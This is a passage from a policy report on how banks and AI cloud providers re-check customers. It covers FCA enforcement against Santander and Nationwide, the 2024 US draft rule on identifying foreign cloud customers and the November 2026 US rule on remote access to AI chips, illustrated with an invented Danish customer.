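| December 2016 | The FCA asks about the customer, and the bank blocks the account | |
| 16 March 2017 | The bank closes the account | £269 million |

The software raised its first alert within weeks, but no analyst reviewed it for almost four months. The software classed every alert on a small business as medium risk, and in December 2012 Santander had a backlog of 6,464 medium-risk alerts, the oldest 161 days old. When an analyst did review the alert, the company's own website was enough to show what the company did.

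From March 2014 the bank failed to act. Closing an account depended on emails between the analyst, a manager, senior staff and a separate team, and nobody had the job of checking that the account was closed. The committee's April 2015 decision went no further until someone signed off the minutes on 22 June. The request that followed on 30 June had no result, and the bank could not explain why. A review that October found that 24 accounts the committee had decided to close were still open.

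Santander lost 18 months between the first recommendation and the request from law enforcement. The FCA criticises the bank for failing to ask, when new information arrived in June 2016, whether the request still stood, though not for granting it originally. The account then ran for another six months without proper monitoring.

Other customers set off no alert, because the software applied fixed limits and ignored the deposits each customer had told the bank to expect. A second supposed translation business forecast £15,000 a month and took in £145,000 in October 2013, but was not flagged once in four and a half years. A management company that had forecast £250,000 a year received £1.4 million in the last three months of 2012, also without an alert. A rule that compared each account with its own forecast would have flagged both. The fixed limit flagged the first translation business only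 because its payments had reached 300 times the forecast.

Santander did no scheduled refreshes for small businesses until August 2016, and then only for those it rated high risk. It exempted the rest to save money, reasoning that most would change something in their profile within a few years and so trigger a new risk rating. But the triggers, which included a request for another product, left out jumps in turnover and alerts from the monitoring software. In February 2015, after two investigations, the bank's records still described the company's business as secretarial and translation work.

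The FCA fined Santander UK £107.8 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling early. The bank accepted the findings and pointed out that business banking customers made up 4 percent of its customers in 2017.

### Nationwide and its personal accounts

Nationwide, a building society with about 18 million customers, did not offer business current accounts, and its terms barred customers from using personal accounts for business. Nationwide knew that some did so anyway. In October 2016 its internal auditors counted about 2,700 such accounts, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). These accounts received between 40 and 2,700 payments a month, compared with four for the average personal customer.

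In September 2017 a management board decided to tolerate the problem for three months, because Nationwide planned to launch a business account and move these customers to it. The board renewed the decision in May 2018, although an internal assessment had found that business users accounted for 10 percent of all monitoring alerts and internal reports. Nationwide dropped the planned product around April 2020 and only then built a way to find the accounts. By July 2021 its model had flagged 133,200 customers for possible review, and Nationwide eventually decided to close about 16,000 accounts.

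Nationwide was no better at keeping customer records current. In 2019 it began to collect fuller information, but only from new customers and those who took another product, about 5 percent of its customers in the year to March 2020. Its policy was to refresh every customer's file at least every five years, but for most customers it had no system for doing this, and the only event that triggered re-screening was opening another account. In 2020 it rated just over 2,000 of its 18 million customers as high risk. Better software later identified more than 18,000 others who might be high risk.

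One customer joined Nationwide in 2014, declaring an income of £80,000 and a home address that contained the word "office". In July 2019 he applied for another account from an address that Nationwide linked to a fraud network in October. The FCA thinks Nationwide should then have reviewed him by the end of the year. From spring 2020 he fraudulently claimed furlough payments, which HMRC, the UK tax authority, paid to help employers keep their staff during the pandemic. A furlough payment into a personal account was a strong sign of business use, though many of the 5,191 Nationwide accounts that received one may have belonged to genuine small employers.

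- **July 2020:** He has received about £100,000. An employee reports the account, and a reviewer decides that it is not suspicious.
- **December 2020:** Auditors studying business use notice that this account has received more furlough money than any other. Nationwide alerts the authorities in January but neither restricts the account nor asks the customer for more information.
- **March 2021:** Call-centre staff report him again. Analysts take no further action, because an internal rule lets them skip a report if they have made a similar one in the past three months. The law contains no such exception.
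- **April to June 2021:** Nationwide opens three savings accounts for him, one of them two days after the first of several very large furlough payments.

Those large payments came to £26.01 million in eight days. Nationwide had a rule for payments above £1 million, but it did not cover BACS, the payment system that HMRC used. The general monitoring software ran once a month, on the previous month's transactions, and analysts had 20 working days to look at an alert. HMRC spotted the fraud before the month ended and had the accounts frozen. It recovered £26.54 million of the £27.36 million he had received in total.

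The reviewer in July 2020 missed the fraud, partly because Nationwide had never collected the information that would show whether a business was genuine. Nationwide suspected a crime from January 2021 but failed to act. The FCA fined it £44.1 million, again after a 30 percent discount.

### A small customer that rents a thousand chips

In spring 2026 Tarnholt, the invented Danish customer, goes from 64 chips to 1,024. Its monthly bill rises to about $2 million at the October 2026 price. The provider can hold back the extra 960 chips until somebody has looked at the order, which is an advantage over the banks, since they generally learned of a payment only once it had arrived.

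A fixed limit meant for the largest customers might let this order through, just as Santander's software did not flag deposits at ten times the forecast. Comparing the order with Tarnholt's own sign-up file would catch it. The file should also describe the expected use in terms the provider can check. "Reads lung scans" is hard to verify, but a provider can at least partly test a promise that Tarnholt's staff will log in only from Denmark. NatWest could have tested the promise of no cash in much the same way.

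NatWest's experience suggests that the account manager, who has just sold $2 million of compute a month, should not judge Tarnholt's explanation. Another employee should judge it, using the sign-up file, any earlier alerts and a fresh extract from the company register, and should ask to see the hospital contract if there is supposed to be one. The extract would show the Luxembourg shareholder and so reveal the sale that the provider missed the previous August. Nobody would have checked if Tarnholt had stayed at 64 chips. Nationwide left the same gap by updating only the files of customers who wanted something new.

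Delay matters more with chips than with money, because HMRC got most of its money back, but nobody can undo a training run once the customer has copied the finished model. Suppose the provider delivered first and reviewed later. At the rate calculated earlier, the 1,024 chips would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations during a four-month backlog like Santander's, and about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> more during a further 18 months of inaction. Even on Nationwide's timetable, an analyst might not look at the order for nearly two months.

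At Santander, an account stayed open if nobody did anything. A compute provider could reverse that default by keeping Tarnholt at 64 chips until a named employee approves the increase. If it decides to close the account, it could also set a date on which the software cuts off access. If the police ask it to keep the account running, it should set a date for asking them whether they still need the account open.

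This would make some honest customers wait, and the banks' figures suggest that the number affected depends heavily on how narrow the search is. Nationwide closed about one account for every eight customers its model flagged. A broad search at Santander for hidden money transmitters produced 2,549 names, and a sample suggested that most were wrongly flagged. A narrower search in 2017 picked out 141 customers, of whom 39 had already left or were leaving and another 48 were referred for possible closure. Sixteenfold orders are probably rare enough for a provider to have someone review each one.

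## The 2024 US draft rule on identifying foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and keep checking them, roughly as banks do. The draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was written by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The requirement to check existing customers again takes up one sentence of the rule's 38 pages in the Federal Register, and BIS left most of the design to the providers.

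### The orders behind the draft

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers. The order was a response to attackers renting American servers to steal data and spy. It covered both opening an account and "the maintenance of an existing Account", so officials had a mandate for re-verification from the start.

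The deadline for a proposal was 18 July 2021, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules. That September, the Department of Commerce published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice asking the public how such rules should work, and received 21 comments. The department did not send a full draft to the White House for review until August 2023.

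Before the review ended, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which added two requirements. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their own customers, and providers would have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

The resulting draft applied to US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks, including US resellers and companies that offer free trials. BIS left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not cover them. US customers would not have had to prove their identity, but providers would have had to ask every applicant enough questions to tell who was foreign.

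A US customer can also come under foreign ownership later. BIS wrote in its explanation of the draft that providers would then have to verify the customer. Under the rule text, however, the requirements would stop applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were all American. Under that wording, a Delaware start-up could sell itself to a foreign buyer without having to tell its provider.

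### Checks after the account opens

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme, a document describing how it collects, verifies and stores customers' details. For re-verification, the programme would have had to include "risk-based procedures" for making customers report new beneficial owners and for "periodic continued verification" of the information they had given.

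BIS set no interval for the periodic check and did not say which records a provider should consult, or which events other than a new owner should prompt an early check. One provider could have checked every month and another every five years, and each could have argued that its choice suited its risks. US banks have similar freedom, but under the draft rule the word "periodic" rules out never checking a customer again.

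If the draft were law when Tarnholt's founders sold 70 percent of the company to the Luxembourg holding company, Tarnholt would have to report any new beneficial owner. Only an individual can be a beneficial owner, so neither the holding company nor the Shenzhen group that owns it would count. If the group's chairman owned 40 percent of the group, he would indirectly hold 28 percent of Tarnholt, which is above the 25 percent threshold. If thousands of small investors owned the group, none of them would reach the threshold. Tarnholt would then have to report the sale only if someone had gained "substantial control", a phrase on which BIS was still asking for comments.

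The founders' holdings fall from 50 percent each to 15 percent, so they also drop below the ownership threshold. The main rule covered only owners whom a customer adds, but the form on which providers would describe their procedures to BIS referred to "adding or removing" owners. A careful provider would have followed the form, since a founder's departure may be the only visible sign of a sale.

All of this depends on Tarnholt telling the truth. The draft's best evidence beyond the customer's own statements was a log of the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. BIS tied this log to "ongoing verification" of who owned or controlled the account, but oddly listed it among the information to collect before the account was opened. The same list included the places from which the customer would use the service. Tarnholt's provider would therefore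 have had a statement that the staff worked in Denmark and, by the winter, a record of engineers logging in from Shenzhen.

A provider that compared the two could have noticed the change within a day. BIS required providers to collect the log but did not require them to compare it with anything. (Engineers who routed their traffic through a Danish server would have defeated the comparison anyway.)

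When Tarnholt's order grew from 64 chips to 1,024, the identity rules would not have required a new check. The AI provisions might have applied, because a provider would have had to report a training run within 15 days of learning about it, even if the customer had originally agreed to something smaller. "Knowledge" included awareness that a run was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty to report by ignoring the signs. The report would have named the customer's ultimate beneficial owner and given the run's expected start and end dates, the estimated number of operations and the chip model. BIS had not yet set the technical threshold for model size and planned to do so in later notices.

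The draft also gave the Commerce Secretary power to order providers to restrict or close the accounts of particular foreign persons, or of customers in a whole country, if they were using US cloud services for cyberattacks. Each order would have required providers to search their existing customers again. The rule text gave providers at least 180 days to comply, but BIS put the period at 30 days in its explanation of the rule. Either period would give attackers who can quickly switch servers ample time to move.

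### Resellers, yearly certificates and old records

US providers could work only with foreign resellers that had their own identification programme. If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no programme, or was making no honest effort to prevent attacks, the provider had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

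BIS contradicted itself on whether resellers would have to re-verify customers. One provision included the periodic check among resellers' duties, and another listed the same duties without it. The difference matters because if resellers checked only at sign-up, a customer could avoid later checks by renting through one.

The draft rule would have required providers to send BIS a certificate every year for themselves and for each foreign reseller. They would have had to describe how they verified customers, learned of ownership changes and kept customer information accurate, and to confirm that they had updated their programme for new services and threats. For each foreign customer they had been unable to verify, they would have had to state when they opened the account, what they would do next and when they would close the account.

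This was a yearly check on the provider, and BIS would not have received a fresh verification of each customer. It would still have been useful, because BIS would have seen how often providers chose to re-verify customers and could have told a provider to correct a weak programme, ordered an audit or imposed a fine. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

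Providers would also have had to state in their certificates how often verification failed and how they resolved each case, which would have given some idea of how many honest customers failed the checks.

The two-year period for keeping identity records began only when a customer closed the account or last used it. Tarnholt's March 2025 file would therefore have lasted as long as the company kept using its chips, and a reviewer could have compared it with the company's current details. However, a provider could delete the file of an open account that nobody had used for two years. BIS asked the public whether a foreign user who then returned should have to supply the information again. Requiring this would have been sensible, because sudden use after a long gap may mean that the account has a new user.

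### Watching behaviour instead of checking identity

A provider could have avoided the identity programme by persuading the Commerce Secretary that it deterred abuse in another way. It needed an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which works much like a behaviour-triggered review. The provider would:

1. list the warning signs that fit its services, drawing on its own past incidents and on alerts from others;
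2. watch for those signs, which include suspicious identity documents, unusual activity on an account and reports from victims or the police;
3. choose a response, such as contacting the customer, changing its passwords, suspending the account or deciding that no action was necessary;
4. update the list as attackers changed their methods.

The board or a senior manager had to approve and oversee the programme. In deciding on an exemption, the Secretary would also have considered whether the provider helped the police with investigations, and whether it had joined a consortium in which providers pooled information about threats without exposing customers' data. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time.

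Monitoring customers' behaviour is a reasonable alternative to checking their identity when the aim is to stop cybercrime. A thief with a stolen passport and credit card may pass an identity check, but the way they use the servers can still reveal them. Behaviour can also reveal an intruder who has broken into an honest customer's account, where a new identity check would find nothing wrong.

The exemption is much less suited to the other reasons for identifying customers. BIS defined a warning sign as something that points to a possible cyberattack. Tarnholt's new owners are training a language model, not attacking anyone, so a programme built on that definition would give the provider no reason to flag them. An exempt provider might never learn about the sale. It would still have had to report large training runs, which the exemption did not cover, and would then have needed to find out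 who owned the customer.

In the Fowler Oldfield case, NatWest's analysts had to judge alerts without an identity file. An exempt provider's analysts might have to do the same, which is another reason to keep the file. In 2021, many commenters hoped that good security practice would earn them an exemption and spare them the cost of the rules, while some thought that any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order.

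### The government's cost estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the draft would cost US companies between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year. (Its text gives the lower figure as $270,672, which results from spreading the start-up costs at a 3 percent discount rate instead of 7 percent.)

| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
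| Writing an identification programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it every year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and training runs | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |

The wide range comes mostly from BIS's uncertainty about who sells cloud services. For the low estimate, BIS counted 25 core providers and assumed that 20 of them would need to set up a programme. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, and it left out their compliance costs because foreign companies would bear them.

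Checking one new customer would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. BIS assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that fell under the rule. The low estimate covers only 2,000 new accounts a year across the core of the US cloud industry, which is hard to believe because BIS noted that four large providers dominate the market. If one of them opened 500,000 foreign accounts a year, its checks would cost about $19.5 million. The high estimate covers 1.8 million accounts. That total may be closer to the truth, but BIS reached it by counting customers that telecommunications resellers probably don't have.

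The estimate also leaves out the cost of re-checking existing customers. BIS mentioned monitoring among the tasks, but it calculated the cost of checks only from the number of new accounts. A rough correction using BIS's own figures assumes that every account stays open for five years, that a provider already has five years' worth of customers, and that a repeat check also costs $39. Checking each customer on every anniversary before the account closes would mean four extra checks per account, adding about $312,000 a year to the low estimate and $286 million to the high one, for totals of about $588,000 and $458 million. One extra check halfway through the five years would add only about $72 million to the high estimate.

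Depending on the interval, which BIS left open, repeat checks could therefore have more than doubled the cost of the rule. A repeat check might cost less than $39 if software can compare the customer's file with a company register, and much more if an analyst has to trace a Luxembourg holding company to its owners.

BIS did not estimate the benefits in dollars, because it lacked the data to say how many attacks the rule would prevent. The public therefore could not judge whether even the cheaper version was worth its cost.

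### The objections

Commenters on the 2021 notice generally accepted that providers should verify new customers, and many supported keeping records, but most expected substantial costs. Several asked to be allowed to match the checks to the risk, and BIS agreed. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers after hearing that verifying them would be too burdensome.

BIS took further comments on the full draft until 29 April 2024. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification an important step despite its limitations. They advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules.

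i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns". It expected the rule to harm companies across the internet, users who value their privacy and, in the end, US national security itself. The technology think tank ITIF shared the government's aim, but in ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) it predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters in 2021 had given a simple reason to expect this: skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks.

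This is the most serious objection, because it applies even if the checks cost nothing. It is largely right about the attackers the 2021 order was aimed at. Someone who rents a server for a week under a stolen name will be gone before any periodic check and has no new shareholders to report. The access log and payment details might help the police afterwards, but re-verification would not have stopped the attack.

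The objection is weaker for customers who rent many chips for months. They cannot change provider every week without interrupting their work, so a scheduled check can take place before they leave. They also leave more evidence, including large payments and daily logins by a whole team. BIS wrote the draft mainly to deal with hackers, but its periodic checks would have been better suited to long-term renters of AI chips. Even then, the provider would have needed information from someone other than the customer, and the draft did not clearly require providers to seek it.

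The cost objection also depends on the size of the customer. A $39 check is trivial next to Tarnholt's monthly bill, but it costs as much as 14 hours of rental for somebody who wants one H100 for an afternoon. BIS could have met much of this objection by requiring repeat checks only for customers above a certain size. The draft had no such threshold. However, the Secretary could exempt particular types of account, and a provider could have justified lighter checks on small customers as "risk-based".

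Some commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to providers abroad if the government restricted their access. The draft rule made this easier by excluding American providers' foreign subsidiaries. Tarnholt might have avoided the checks by signing with an American company's Irish subsidiary, if the subsidiary ran its own data centre and did not resell its parent's service. Matching rules in Europe would have closed this gap, so the advice to bring in allies makes sense for identity checks as well as for AI monitoring.

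### What became of the draft

BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main rules for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but none on identifying foreign cloud customers. The list covers only the most important planned rules, so the omission suggests that the draft was a low priority but does not show that BIS had abandoned it.

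The government would need to rewrite the draft before reviving it, because the reseller programmes and training reports came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The basic identity checks, however, came from Trump's 2021 order. That order also mentions verifying "sub-lessees", so it might support some checks on resellers' customers, and it would certainly support periodic verification.

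BIS has meanwhile turned to export controls. The 2024 draft never required providers to ask for a customer's ultimate parent, so even a provider that had followed it fully might not know who Tarnholt's ultimate parent is. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, that fact is decisive.

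## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States may need a US export licence because of who rents its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this rule as section 744.24 of the export regulations. The rule covers chips a data centre already owns as well as new purchases, so a provider that checks customers only at sign-up may later need a licence without realising it.

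### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export controls apply when goods, software or technical information reach a foreign country or buyer. Before November 2026, a supplier already needed a licence to sell an advanced AI chip to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chip was going to a third country. Renting the company a chip in Malaysia did not require that licence, because the chip stayed with its Malaysian owner and only instructions and results crossed the border.

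BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download it or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

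In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS warned that selling chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train AI models for companies from China or other embargoed countries, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. On the same day, it published guidance for chip sellers on spotting diversion. Neither document stopped a Chinese company from renting chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

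That month BIS also announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had incorporated some of BIS's earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster writes that companies were left unsure how much of that guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

By then, cloud access had become "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

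### When a licence is needed

BIS did not simply declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley finds that the new rule narrows the old opinions without entirely overturning them. Section 744.24 still regulates the supply of chips, but it makes the later rental a reason to require a licence. A company needs one to export a chip, send it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country when all of these conditions hold:

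- The chip belongs to one of the classes of advanced AI chips that BIS controls, or is inside a server that does.
- The company has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chip while giving certain customers a significant amount of computing power.
- Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
- Their combined access comes to more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones.

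The embargo list includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). For export purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

The rule still applies to a covered chip that is built into a foreign product. Export law normally does not cover foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exception does not apply here. The rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips.

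As in the 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts. A provider would have a poor defence if it saw a customer's staff log in from Shenzhen every day and deliberately didn't ask who owned the customer.

The three kinds of supply all concern chips that leave the United States or are already abroad, so a data centre in Virginia falls outside the test. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. The rule matters for Tarnholt, the invented Danish company with a Chinese ultimate parent, only if its US provider keeps the 1,024 chips abroad, so this example assumes they are in Sweden.

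### The threshold in chips

The threshold, expressed as a number of chips, is 12,000,000 divided by the product of each chip's operation rate, in trillions per second, and the bit length of the operation. The calculations below use Nvidia's published 8-bit rates, not the higher rates it quotes for operations that skip zeros.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 4,500 |
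| TPP per chip (rate × 8) | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip | 757.96 | 333.33 |
| Fewest chips above the threshold | 758 | 334 |

Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers are enough to cross the threshold. At the October 2026 price, renting 758 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the largest developers. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100's peak rate is about half its 8-bit rate. Running around the clock at 40 percent of that 16-bit peak, the cluster would perform about 7.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month. It would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the size at which the revoked Executive Order 14110 would initially have required providers to report a training run. It could still train a useful smaller model within a year, or run an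 already trained model for many users.

TPP measures how much computing power customers can access at one time, not how much computing they do over time. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay under the threshold, while one that rented 1,000 for a month would cross it, even though the first could do almost 17 times as much computing.

### Why the check has to continue

BIS wrote the rule to cover changes of use. If a data centre starts giving such customers more than the threshold after it has received its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. Transfers include "indirect" provision, so renting through an intermediary does not remove the duty.

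A provider therefore has to keep a running total. The total can pass 12 million in several ways, and only some of them involve a new customer:

| What changes | Total TPP before | Total TPP after |
|---|---:|---:|
| A Chinese group buys a customer that rents 1,024 H100s | 0 | 16.2 million |
| A Chinese-owned customer replaces 400 H100s with 400 B200s | 6.3 million | 14.4 million |
| Nine Chinese start-ups rent 80 H100s each, and a tenth does the same | 11.4 million | 12.7 million |
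| A provider links two sites where Chinese-owned customers use 500 and 400 H100s | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | 14.2 million |

The provider has to approve any new chips, customer or network link, so it can redo the sum before agreeing. This check would be instant and take little effort, provided the provider has the right parent company on file for every customer. It is much harder to catch a change when another company buys a customer, because the provider doesn't approve that deal.

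Small customers can also push a provider over the limit. Tarnholt's original 64 chips come to about 1 million TPP, far below the limit, but that would be enough if other Chinese-owned customers already used 11.5 million. A provider therefore can't safely check ownership only for accounts above 758 chips unless it has another way to keep the combined total under the limit.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so a provider may get a licence, but it has to know that it needs one.

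Tarnholt's provider does not know about the new parent, although Tarnholt alone had put the provider over the threshold before the rule existed. A yearly refresh in March 2026 could have found the parent in time, but on a three-year schedule, the next refresh would come more than a year after the deadline. To meet the deadline, a provider has to search its whole customer list now, whatever its usual schedule.

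If the Shenzhen group had waited until June 2027 to buy Tarnholt, the 90-day period would be long over. The provider would need a licence to keep supplying all 1,024 chips, or could cut Tarnholt to 757 if it had no other such customers. Removing 267 chips would cost the provider about $527,000 a month in rent, at the October 2026 price. That loss gives it a strong reason not to check its customers too closely, and also a reason to secure the right to reduce orders in its contracts in advance.

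### What the provider must find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries. The search is broader than the licence test, since they would have to find a Chinese investor with a minority stake even if the customer's ultimate parent was in Denmark.

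BIS's summary of the rule gives no interval for repeating these checks. The duty to check again follows from the change-of-use provision, much as US banks must update a customer's file when they learn something that affects the customer's risk. An examiner would therefore have to ask what the provider knew and when.

Another part of the rule does include a monthly deadline. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt on condition of monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This condition applies to hardware shipments and does not set a monthly schedule for re-verifying cloud customers.

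Providers looking for warning signs can start with the May 2025 guidance and the general KYC advice in the export regulations. Under that advice, companies should look into anything suspicious about a transaction and should not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. The regulations generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A useful file for a cloud provider would record the customer's parent company, the source and date of that information, the number and type of chips, and the total TPP on each date it changed.

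The January 2026 policy on exporting certain chips to China suggests what licensing officers might want to see. Under that policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security required the buyer's KYC procedures, a list of remote users, and testing of every shipment by a qualified outside laboratory before it left the United States. A similar outside check of the user list would be useful, because a list of names is much easier to fake than a chip.

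### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it means that whether a licence is needed depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is the hardest thing for a provider to verify.

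Suppose a Chinese video app rents 5,000 H100s in Sweden to recommend clips. If it later uses half of them to train a general-purpose language model, it will be using 39.6 million TPP for a purpose outside the exemption. Its owner, contract and bill would not change, so repeating the identity check would not reveal the new use. The provider would have to monitor how the customer uses the chips or ask for evidence of what is running on them.

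### The government's case, and the objections

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls on supplying chips to Chinese companies. This is a good argument, since a control on buying chips achieves much less if the buyer can rent them. BIS fears that models trained or run on these chips could support weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

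The rule's unusual origin may make it harder to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS also issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so they may have to apply for licences while the terms could still change.

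Morrison Foerster advises companies to use those comments to question the threshold and the way it counts "linked" data centres together. Linked data centres are sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Most large clouds work at least partly this way. The firm suggests operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

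Because the sum covers one provider at a time, many small customers can push a provider over the limit, while a large customer can avoid it by using several providers. A cloud company that already serves Chinese-owned firms with 750 H100s would need a licence before it rented nine more to a Hong Kong hospital. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, for a total of 33 million TPP, without putting any of them over the limit. Splitting the chips this way would slow down training, because chips that train a model together need very fast connections between them. If the developer only wanted to run a finished model for its users, it could split the work among the three sites fairly easily.

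The law firm Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies "significant but contestable". The operators of those data centres may have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now says that some of them needed a licence all along, applying for one before February could mean handing over evidence about earlier conduct, so an operator might prefer to drop the customer quietly.

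Enforcement abroad is the largest practical difficulty. BIS can refuse to license future chips, put an operator on the Entity List, or pressure the operator's government with import restrictions and a worse position in the US export system. These measures would hurt a company that plans to expand, but an operator that already has the chips it needs has less to lose and may be out of reach of American inspectors. Its customer checks might consist only of a form on which every customer denies having a Chinese parent company.

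In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds try to estimate how much enforcement matters. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total that Chinese firms can use. Under robust enforcement, the US lead in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. That scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to licences for exporting the H200 chip to China, so the rule on remote access would produce only part of the difference.

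By 2030, the result would depend mostly on China's own chip factories. Rhodium puts the US lead at 17 times if their output grows slowly and 5 times if it grows quickly. The second figure gives some support to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who argue that tighter controls will only speed up China's efforts to do without American chips. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" in which Washington commits to neither strict controls nor a deal.

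One version of such a deal would let Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. In that case, Rhodium expects the US lead to shrink to between three and five times by 2030. It thinks Washington must close the unregulated routes under either policy, since the US can't bargain over access that anyone can get elsewhere. Providers would then have to verify openly Chinese customers and keep them within agreed limits, which is easier than finding hidden ones.

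### The first two weeks

The chip trade reacted before most of the deadlines arrived. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans.

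The halted shipments probably have more to do with the new licences for those countries than with checks on cloud customers. The sales by operators with Chinese tenants are better evidence that section 744.24 itself is having an effect. Banks may also help enforce the rule, because a lender that wants to be repaid has reason to check whether it will soon be illegal to serve a data centre's main tenant.

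SemiAnalysis values the trade involved at at least about $11 billion in 2026, based on public trade statistics. Most of the year had passed before the rule took effect, so the figure indicates how much business is exposed, not how much the rule has stopped. Many of the servers were also imported directly into China, which checks on cloud customers would not have prevented. SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

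SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the same post. This figure comes closer to measuring the rule's effect, but the lasting loss could be much smaller because some of the delayed business may return once licences arrive. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the threshold, because scattered sites can stay under it more easily than one large training cluster.

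### The Remote Access Security Act

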